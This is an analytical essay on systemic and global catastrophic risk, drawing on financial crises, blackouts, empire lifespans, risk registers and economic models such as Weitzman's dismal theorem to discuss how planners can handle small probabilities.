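The 2008 financial crisis is the clearest recent example of a loss that spread far beyond its source. In 2009, Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, compared expected losses of about $250 billion on risky American mortgages with a predicted loss of $4.7 trillion in world output, about 19 times as much. The damage spread partly through direct debts between banks. It also spread because banks held similar assets, and because lenders who couldn't tell which banks were in trouble stopped lending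 to many of them.

The crisis is also good evidence that complexity can hide danger. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its safest class of certain mortgage-related securities a 0.12% chance of default over five years, but about 28% defaulted. The agency's models greatly underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell across the country.

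It is less clear that financial connections make crises more common. In *Is the Crisis Problem Growing More Severe?* (2001), Bordo, Eichengreen and colleagues found that crises had been twice as frequent since 1973 as in the decades just after the Second World War, but also twice as frequent as before 1914, when money already moved freely between countries. So policy and regulation must matter too. They found little evidence that crises had become longer or costlier, though they were writing before the 2008 financial crisis.

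On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

The computers failed together because they ran the same software, not because one failure caused another, so this was mainly a case of lost diversity. If ten companies had each supplied a tenth of the customers, an outage somewhere would have been about ten times as likely, but each would have affected a tenth as many computers. The total harm would have been similar unless large outages do disproportionate damage, as they probably do when hospitals can't send patients elsewhere.

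The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was a cascade. High voltage made generators disconnect to prevent damage, which raised the voltage further, and within seconds mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. European grid operators described it as the first blackout of its kind on their system, so the record of earlier blackouts would have given little warning of it.

The links with France and Morocco disconnected automatically, which kept most of the damage within the peninsula. Operators then used the same links to help restart the grid, and nearly all customers had power again by the next morning. A link that can disconnect quickly in an emergency seems much safer than one that can't, and researchers miss this difference when they only count links.

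Hines, Apt and Talukdar, in *Large Blackouts in North America* (2009), found that large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite better technology and efforts to prevent them. This counts against the view that engineers steadily remove such risks, though it doesn't show that the risks are growing.

All three failures were damaging, but none came close to killing a tenth of humanity. They support the claim that failures spread in connected systems, but also show that people can often contain the damage and recover. No one knows whether people could still do so if power, finance and food failed together for months.

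### Whether states become fragile with age

Historians have a longer record of failed states than engineers have of failed power grids. If states become more complex as they age, as Tainter's theory suggests, older states should be more likely to collapse.

Samuel Arbesman studied the lifespans of 41 ancient empires in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011). They lasted about 220 years on average, and the pattern fitted a constant risk of ending, so an empire that had lasted 300 years was no more likely to end in the next decade than a new one. Scheffer and colleagues studied hundreds of premodern states in *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023) and found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off.

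The later study has far more cases, and its result is hard to explain by fixed differences between states. If some states were always weak and others always strong, the weak ones would disappear first and the average risk would fall with age. Something must have made many states more vulnerable as they grew older.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest complexity as one possible cause, along with inequality, environmental damage and rulers who took too much from their subjects. A state can end through conquest or a change of dynasty while most people carry on as before, so these figures are a poor guide to the chance of a global catastrophe.

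### A panel's view of neglected risks

In November 2026, the journal *One Earth* published a horizon scan of global catastrophic risks by Giuseppe Dal Prá, William Sutherland and colleagues. A horizon scan is a structured search for issues that may become important. The panel looked for emerging or neglected contributors to events that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt food, energy, government or other essential systems.

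Cremades (2026), one of the 30 authors, lists the 15 highest-scoring issues. The use of AI in nuclear weapons systems came first, followed by governments' lack of capacity to act and cascading failures in global food supplies. The collapse of trade networks after the loss of key hubs came 11th. Five of the issues centre on AI and six on climate change. Many would reduce food supplies, including extreme heat, nuclear winter and damage to trade hubs.

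The scan is good evidence that many specialists worry about connections between risks. But the panel was looking for neglected issues, so the scan doesn't measure how likely a crisis is, and its ranking is not an order of probability. Cremades says that several items have become more urgent since the panel did its work in 2024, including autonomous weapons and the closure of shipping routes that carry food and fertiliser. Some of the panel's concerns were evidently well placed, but a proper test would also count the items that have not become more urgent.

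### The case that complexity makes people safer

Complex systems often contain backups. If a hospital has three independent power supplies, and each has a 10% chance of failing in a storm, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if all three are vulnerable to flooding, a 1% chance of a flood that disables them raises the total to about 1.1%. Backups work best when they differ from each other, which is one reason the loss of diversity matters.

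Trade protects people in a similar way. Suppose each of ten regions has an independent 10% chance per year of losing half its harvest, and people can cope with losing up to a fifth of their food.

| | Regions keep their own food | Regions share all food |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given region goes hungry | 10% | 0.16% |
| Chance that at least one region goes hungry | 65% | 0.16% |
| Chance that all ten go hungry | 1 in 10 billion | 0.16% |

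When the regions share food, no one goes hungry unless at least five harvests fail in the same year. Each region then goes hungry about 60 times less often, but when one does, they all do. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare this to tying 100 ladders together, which makes each ladder less likely to fall but means that if they do fall, they all fall at once.

Burgess and Donaldson, in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?* (2010), found that poor rains caused far fewer deaths in colonial Indian districts once railways reached them. But this protection depends on people continuing to trade in a bad year. Economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that about 45% of the rise in world rice prices between 2006 and 2008 came from governments changing trade restrictions to protect their own consumers.

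Connections also help spread warnings and remedies. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, which was about as strong, killed fewer than 5,000 there in 2007, after the country had built shelters and a warning system. The World Meteorological Organization reported in 2021 that deaths from weather disasters had fallen to about a third of their 1970s level by the 2010s, even though recorded disasters had increased fivefold. Some of that increase reflects better reporting.

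Air travel helped spread Covid-19, but scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks and had effective vaccines within a year. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented between 14 million and 20 million deaths in its first year. Isolation can also leave people vulnerable to disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Ships carried the diseases, but long separation had left people without immunity.

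Growth may also make the world safer. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell that a richer world will eventually be able to devote more of its resources to protecting itself. Tainter predicts the opposite, and the outcome probably depends on whether people use their gains to build reserves or to increase output.

The strongest reply is that falling disaster deaths are mainly evidence about frequent, local disasters. In the example of the ten regions, a historian would probably see centuries of success before the first shared famine. If connections remove small crises, we should expect the same decline in deaths whether the rare large crisis is mild or terrible.

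### Higher probability or a larger worst case

The evidence doesn't establish that systemic crises have become more likely. Banking crises became more frequent after 1973, large American blackouts stayed about as frequent, and flying became much safer. There have been too few global crises to measure a trend directly. If we count the 2008 crisis and Covid-19 as the only two global crises since 1945, the record is consistent with any constant rate between about one every 11 years and one every 330 years. We could easily miss a doubling of the risk halfway through the period.

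Arnscheidt and colleagues think both the likelihood and the severity of the worst outcomes have increased. The claim about severity is easier to support because it requires only that people depend on systems that could fail, though it rests more on reasoning than on observation. Synthetic fertiliser now helps to feed nearly half of the world's people, and cities need continuous supplies of power, fuel and food from far away. A long global interruption to these supplies could therefore kill billions, whereas few people depended on such systems in 1800.

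A larger worst case still falls well short of human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins call extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats combined, and the people who rely least on global supplies would be among the most likely to survive.

Hidden danger, by contrast, is mainly a reason to use a wider range around an estimate. If the estimate is already close to zero, like the one for the mortgage securities, most of that widening has to be upward.

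Connections may still be worthwhile even if they replace many local crises with a rare global one. Sharing food in the ten-region example cuts the expected amount of hunger by about 98%. To cancel that gain, hunger in a shared famine would have to be about 60 times as harmful to each region as hunger in a local one. Such a large difference is possible if the regions could always have relied on their neighbours for help in a local famine but would have nobody to turn to in a global one.

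## How long-run plans can handle very small probabilities

Suppose a trust builds a seed bank to last 500 years, and each year there is a 0.2% chance of a disaster that would destroy it. The chance that it lasts is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. Halving the yearly risk would raise that to about 61%.

| Chance that the seed bank survives | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of 0.2% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
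| Yearly risk of 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| Risk dismissed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dismissing the risk barely affects a trustee's estimates for the next five years, but it makes those for the next 500 badly wrong, which can change what the trust buys. Suppose the trust can afford either to store 30% more seeds or to halve the yearly risk. If the trustee assumes the building will survive, more seeds look better. But if the seeds are for people 500 years from now, the building has only a 37% chance of lasting that long, so the larger collection is worth on average 1.3 × 37%, or 48%, of a full collection. Halving the risk raises the chance of survival, and so the average value, to 61%.

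The safer option isn't always better. If people use the seeds every year, the total over all 500 years is what matters, and the larger collection is slightly better by that measure. The trust has to do the calculation to find this out, and it can't if it has rounded the risk to zero.

### Standard cost-benefit analysis

Planners usually compare a measure's cost with the expected loss it would prevent. If a disaster has a 0.2% yearly chance and would do $10 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $20 billion a year. A measure that halves the risk would prevent $10 billion of expected loss a year, so it is worth funding at $4 billion a year.

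An official who doubts the 0.2% can instead work out how likely the disaster must be for the programme to break even. At $4 billion a year, the break-even point is a yearly chance of 0.08%, or one in 1,250. The official then has to judge only whether the real chance is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating the chance exactly. This doesn't help when the plausible range runs from far below the break-even point to far above it, as it often does for engineered pandemics.

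Economists usually discount distant losses, partly because they expect people in the future to be richer. At 4% a year, a $1 trillion loss a century from now counts as about $20 billion today, and the same loss in 500 years counts as about $3,000. The assumption that people will be richer is least reliable in a catastrophe, which could leave them much poorer.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that weighing outcomes by their probability can break down. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have lost nearly everything, so the worst outcomes count heavily even if they are unlikely. If their probability doesn't shrink fast enough as they get worse, the expected value of an extra dollar has no limit.

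The simplified example in the table assumes that an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose income has fallen to a tenth of its previous level.

| Income falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance, shrinking slowly | Value × chance | Chance, shrinking fast | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
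| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

An analyst who lists possible outcomes from mild to catastrophic can stop after the first few and get nearly the right answer, provided the chances shrink fast. If they shrink slowly, each outcome matters more than all the earlier ones together. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then infinite, and by this calculation, people should give up almost everything today to protect the future. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

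Weitzman thought it was hard to avoid probabilities that shrink slowly as events get more extreme, because people have little experience of extreme events and can't learn from ordinary ones how fast the probabilities fall. He averaged 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They implied about a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C, before he allowed for gases released by thawing soils. Those figures now look much too high, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that the warming would very likely be between 2 and 5°C, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

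William Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. He accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions. In a longer paper, he explained that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as fat tails.

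Exposure is limited if even human extinction counts as a finite loss, as most people's choices suggest it does. Weitzman avoids an infinite result by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as safety regulators put a value on preventing a death. But the result then depends heavily on that value. In the slowly shrinking example, stopping the calculation at an income of 1/1,000 rather than 1/100 makes the total about ten times as large.

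So the theorem is a good reason to distrust any analysis that leaves out the worst outcomes because they are improbable, and to ask how much the result changes when they are included. It doesn't show that society should spend without limit on preventing catastrophes.

### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

Even when no one disputes the probabilities, officials can make mistakes by studying each catastrophe separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two disasters, each certain to halve consumption at some future date unless prevented. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption both now and at that date.

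Suppose there are two possible disasters, and preventing each costs 35% of consumption. If people can stop only one, they should be willing to give up as much as 40% of their consumption to do so, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But after paying to stop one, they would be willing to give up only 33% of what is left to stop the other, so they do best by preventing exactly one. A further sacrifice hurts more after a large one, and people have less to fear from the second disaster once the first is gone.

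The second effect can also make prevention more valuable. If there were only one disaster, people would pay 33% rather than 40% to stop it. An analyst who studies climate change or pandemics as if nothing else could go wrong will therefore tend to undervalue prevention.

For a longer list of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck convert the benefit B and cost K of preventing each one into units of welfare. The best set of projects is the one that maximises

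(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)…].

When society prevents several catastrophes, the benefits add up but the costs multiply, so a project that is worthwhile alone can make a large programme worse. "Averting Catastrophes" applies this reasoning to seven catastrophes, each costing between 1% and 4% of consumption to prevent. With moderate aversion to risk, society should prevent a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With stronger aversion, it should prevent the climate catastrophe, which is rarer but much more damaging, and leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

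Martin and Pindyck call the inputs rough, and several are little more than guesses. But with their figures for moderate risk aversion, the best five projects are worth as much as a permanent 29% rise in consumption, and all seven together are worth a 27% rise, so doing all seven would lose far less than doing none.

The problem also arises only when the projects are large compared with the economy, or when there are very many of them. One per cent of American consumption is roughly $200 billion a year, hundreds of times what NASA spends on planetary defence. At present levels of spending, Martin and Pindyck's result is hardly a reason to reject a cheap precaution.

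### Defence in depth

Some planning methods can work with less precise probabilities. Defence in depth, for example, puts several layers of protection between a hazard and the worst outcome. Prevention stops the event from starting, response keeps it from spreading, and resilience helps people survive and recover if it does.

Suppose a dangerous outbreak starts in 2% of years, one in five outbreaks escapes containment, and half of those that escape cause a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

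0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002,

or 0.2%, the same as for the seed bank. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the total. Cutting each of them by a fifth has almost the same effect, because 0.8³ is about 0.51. This may well be cheaper, since the first improvements to a neglected layer usually cost the least.

Improving a layer of defence cuts the risk from outbreaks by the same proportion even if outbreaks are ten times rarer than planners think. Planners can therefore compare layers without knowing the overall risk, though they need some idea of it to decide how much to spend. The layers must also be reasonably independent, which they might not be in a nuclear war, because it would destroy many of the hospitals and food stores that people would need to recover.

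Preparing for several hazards at once also makes a plan less sensitive to any one estimate. Food reserves, for example, would help in a famine caused by a large volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. Suppose the estimated yearly chances of a famine from each cause are 0.04%, 0.001% and 0.1%, respectively. If the nuclear figure is ten times too high, the corrected total is about 0.05% instead of 0.14%. Food reserves would then lose just under two-thirds of their expected value, while preparations that help only after a nuclear war would lose nine-tenths of theirs.

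Governments find it hard to plan this way. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI, 2026) reviewed climate adaptation plans and found that they increasingly mention systemic risk, but everyday decisions are still organised around particular hazards and sectors. Adapt Research (2026), a New Zealand consultancy, argues that governments should move from listing hazards to building resilience, because the usual methods give too little weight to rare disasters that cross borders.

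### The British risk register

Britain publishes one of the more detailed lists of risks. The *National Risk Register 2026*, released in July, is the public version of a confidential assessment. It covers 95 risks, up from 89 in the 2023 edition, according to Professional Security. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimate its likelihood and impact. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines such a scenario as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes".

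A planning scenario gives hospitals and power companies something definite to prepare for. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and officials put the chance of this at between 5% and 25% over five years. But for a fat-tailed risk, the extremes that such a scenario excludes by definition may account for most of the expected harm.

The likelihood scale also puts every risk below 0.2% in its lowest band, so it doesn't show how much rare risks differ. Likelihood is measured over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for deliberate attacks.

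| Top of the lowest band | Chance in one year | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% in five years (accidents and natural hazards) | 0.04% | 4% |
| 0.2% in two years (deliberate attacks) | 0.1% | 10% |

An attack with nearly a one in ten chance of happening this century could therefore be in the same band as one with a one in a million chance. This could mislead someone designing a power grid to last for decades, though it matters less to an emergency planner who will revise the plan in a few years. Giving the risk over a longer period as well would take almost no extra work, and doing so made people in the insurance experiments more willing to buy cover.

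Officials analyse slow-moving dangers such as climate change and the growing effects of AI separately, because they can't score them as single events. They also leave some highly sensitive risks out of the public register. The register includes a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies, but readers can't tell how far the government plans for a war that involves them.

Several changes in the new edition followed real events. It draws on the Iberian blackout and adds "digital resilience failure" as a risk after the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. Learning from other countries' disasters is sensible, but it can't identify kinds of disaster that haven't happened anywhere yet. The guide partly makes up for this by advising organisations to prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of water or power.

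The Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the UK's earlier planning. Ministers now have a single committee for resilience, and the UK government (2025) reports that departments have updated how they oversee each catastrophic risk. It is too early to know whether these changes have made the country better prepared.

### The American assessment

The United States addressed the largest risks more directly. Its law on global catastrophic risk required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to co-ordinate a 30-year assessment. The research organisation RAND (2024) carried it out, examining AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

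RAND estimated the likelihood of a risk only where it thought that was feasible. For every risk, it described the causes, the uncertainties and whether the danger was likely to change in the next decade. It also suggested matching the response to the quality of the evidence. This approach seems better than inventing a probability for AI risk to compare it with asteroids, but it makes the risks harder to rank when officials have to divide a budget.

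An assessment is useful only if somebody acts on it, and FEMA is now less able to do so. The federal auditor, GAO, found that the agency withdrew its strategic plan in 2025 and cut staff in 2025 and 2026 without first analysing what workforce it needed. In May 2026, a review council recommended that state and local governments lead disaster response and that the federal government support them (NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026)). The council also called for standards for catastrophic planning and exercises.

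State leadership may work well for a hurricane because neighbouring states can send help, but in a nuclear winter or a severe pandemic, every state would need help at the same time.

### What researchers know about resilience

In *No Place to Hide*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on what helps countries withstand global catastrophes. They selected 75 of these from 3,200 search results and added 77 that specialists recommended. They found no country resilient to every hazard, though Australia had the widest range of strengths.

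Many features that help a society in one catastrophe make it more vulnerable in another. An island can close its borders in a pandemic, but it is far from help if its power grid fails. High-yield farms produce more spare food, but they depend on fertiliser that may stop arriving. Good government and decentralised services had the fewest drawbacks. Jehn and colleagues found that low corruption, low inequality and democratic institutions appeared as strengths for every type of catastrophe they studied.

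The documents contain much less evidence than their number suggests. Researchers have studied resilience to nuclear war and pandemics far more than resilience to volcanic eruptions, large cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses, which can destroy electrical equipment. A factor counted if one document mentioned it once, even if the mention came from a model or a theoretical argument. Australia and New Zealand appear often partly because a small group of researchers focuses on them.

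Covid-19 provides some of the best data. Islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, despite generally scoring worse on an index of health security. A planner who relied on the index alone would have misjudged them. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere, so a policy that works on islands may not work in other places. Nobody knows how well these patterns would hold in a catastrophe many times worse.

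Jehn's opinion article *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* describes a huge eruption in Southeast Asia that dims the sun and ruins the next year's harvests across much of the world. He wants governments to include such events in their national risk assessments, agree in advance on trade rules for a global food emergency, and pay for trials of foods that need little sunlight or fertiliser.

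RAND's assessment covered both supervolcanoes and nuclear war, but Jehn and colleagues report that most countries invest little or nothing in preparing for global catastrophes. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson similarly criticize New Zealand's official planning for concentrating on familiar local hazards and leaving out nuclear war, large eruptions abroad and engineered pandemics. Jehn's proposals are fairly cheap, and a government could run food trials and negotiate trade rules without first settling whether the yearly risk is 0.01% or 0.1%.

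### Waste, false alarms and emergency powers

If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.2%, a food reserve has a 94% chance of going unused for 30 years, so the most obvious objection is that the money will probably be wasted. The reserve can still be a good purchase, just as fire insurance can be in a year without a fire. But the same money could have paid for hospitals that people would certainly use, so the reserve's expected benefit has to be greater than theirs. Measures that also help in ordinary years, such as disease surveillance and backup power, are easier to justify.

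Officials who act on small probabilities will inevitably raise some false alarms. If a warning is right 3% of the time, acting on it makes sense when the loss it could prevent is more than about 33 times the cost of acting. Officials can therefore take cheap steps early and wait for stronger evidence before taking expensive ones, much as they did with the asteroid 2024 YR4.

Emergency powers are a more serious worry. Jehn and colleagues cite evidence that societies tend to become more authoritarian during and after crises, which could weaken the democratic institutions that seem to help countries cope. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 makes emergency regulations expire after 30 days to reduce this risk. But during the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new act instead, so the 30-day limit didn't apply. The UK government (2026) has since asked for views on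 reviewing the 2004 act.

This objection applies more strongly to powers that governments improvise in a crisis than to preparation. A country with food stocks and a tested plan has less need for drastic orders. Legislators can also debate limits on emergency powers more carefully in a quiet year than in the first week of an emergency.

### Thorstad's doubts about long-run value

The philosopher David Thorstad assumes for the sake of argument that the risk of extinction is high. He argues that this makes reducing the risk less valuable than many people think, because if humanity escapes one danger, it still has to survive all the later ones.

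In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. Making this century completely safe is then worth no more than one extra century, whatever the risk is. For example, a 0.2% yearly risk adds up to about 18% a century, and surviving this century secures about 5.5 centuries on average, counting this one. Removing this century's risk therefore gains 18% of 5.5 centuries, which is one century. If the risk were 1% a century, surviving this century would secure 100 centuries on average, and removing the 1% chance of losing them would again gain one.

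Likewise, halving the seed bank's 0.2% yearly risk for ten years raises its chance of lasting 500 years only from 36.8% to 37.1%. Halving the risk permanently raises that chance to 61%.

To conclude that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value, people have to assume that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Some expect this because they think humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, but Thorstad doubts that the evidence is strong enough. His doubt is a good objection to claims that a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs everything else, but a much weaker one to ordinary precautions, because a century of life for billions of people is already worth a great deal. For planners, it is mainly a reason to prefer lasting measures, such as treaties and stronger institutions, to a few years of extra spending.

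### How well people respond once they see the danger

Forecasters may also overestimate the chance of catastrophe because they underestimate how well people will respond. *Distant disasters* (Schubert, 2026) asks readers to imagine that the same risks threaten a distant civilisation, which they can watch but can't help. Schubert thinks most people would be more optimistic about that civilisation's response than about humanity's. In his view, many claims that humanity's response will be useless are warnings or expressions of political dissatisfaction rather than genuine predictions.

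Schubert expects the difference to be smaller among serious forecasters, and admits that pessimists may find the exercise confirms their view. A thought experiment also can't show how well people will respond. But the quick development of Covid-19 vaccines and the agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis are some evidence for his view. Someone who assumes today's low spending will continue once the danger is obvious will probably overestimate the risk.

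In both of those cases, people had time to act after they saw the danger, but some hazards don't allow that. According to the British guide, consumers without generators would lose power "instantaneously and without warning" in a total failure of the electricity system. A long-range missile can reach its target in about half an hour. A volcanic famine would develop over months, but a government can't build up a year's food reserve after the harvest has failed, when other countries are trying to buy the same grain.

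Suppose half of the seed bank's 0.2% yearly risk comes from hazards that give plenty of warning, and people prevent 90% of those disasters by responding in time. The yearly risk falls to 0.11%, and the chance of lasting 500 years rises from 37% to 58%. Schubert's point could therefore matter a great deal. But even a perfect response to every visible danger would raise the chance only to 61%, because the other half of the risk comes from hazards that strike before anyone can react, and only precautions taken beforehand could reduce it.
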